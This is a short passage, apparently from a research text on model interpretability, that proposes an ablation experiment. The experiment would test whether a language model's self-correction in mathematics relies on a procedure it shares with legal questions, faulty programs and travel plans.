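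To test directly whether a model corrects itself the same way in every field, researchers could suppress the internal activity that makes it backtrack in mathematics. They would then measure how well it corrects itself on legal questions, faulty programs and travel plans, and compare this with the effect of suppressing equally strong activity chosen at random. If the model could no longer correct itself in any field, it would have a shared procedure, whatever rules make up that procedure. If only its mathematics got worse, what looked like general reasoning would be several separate procedures that use the same words.
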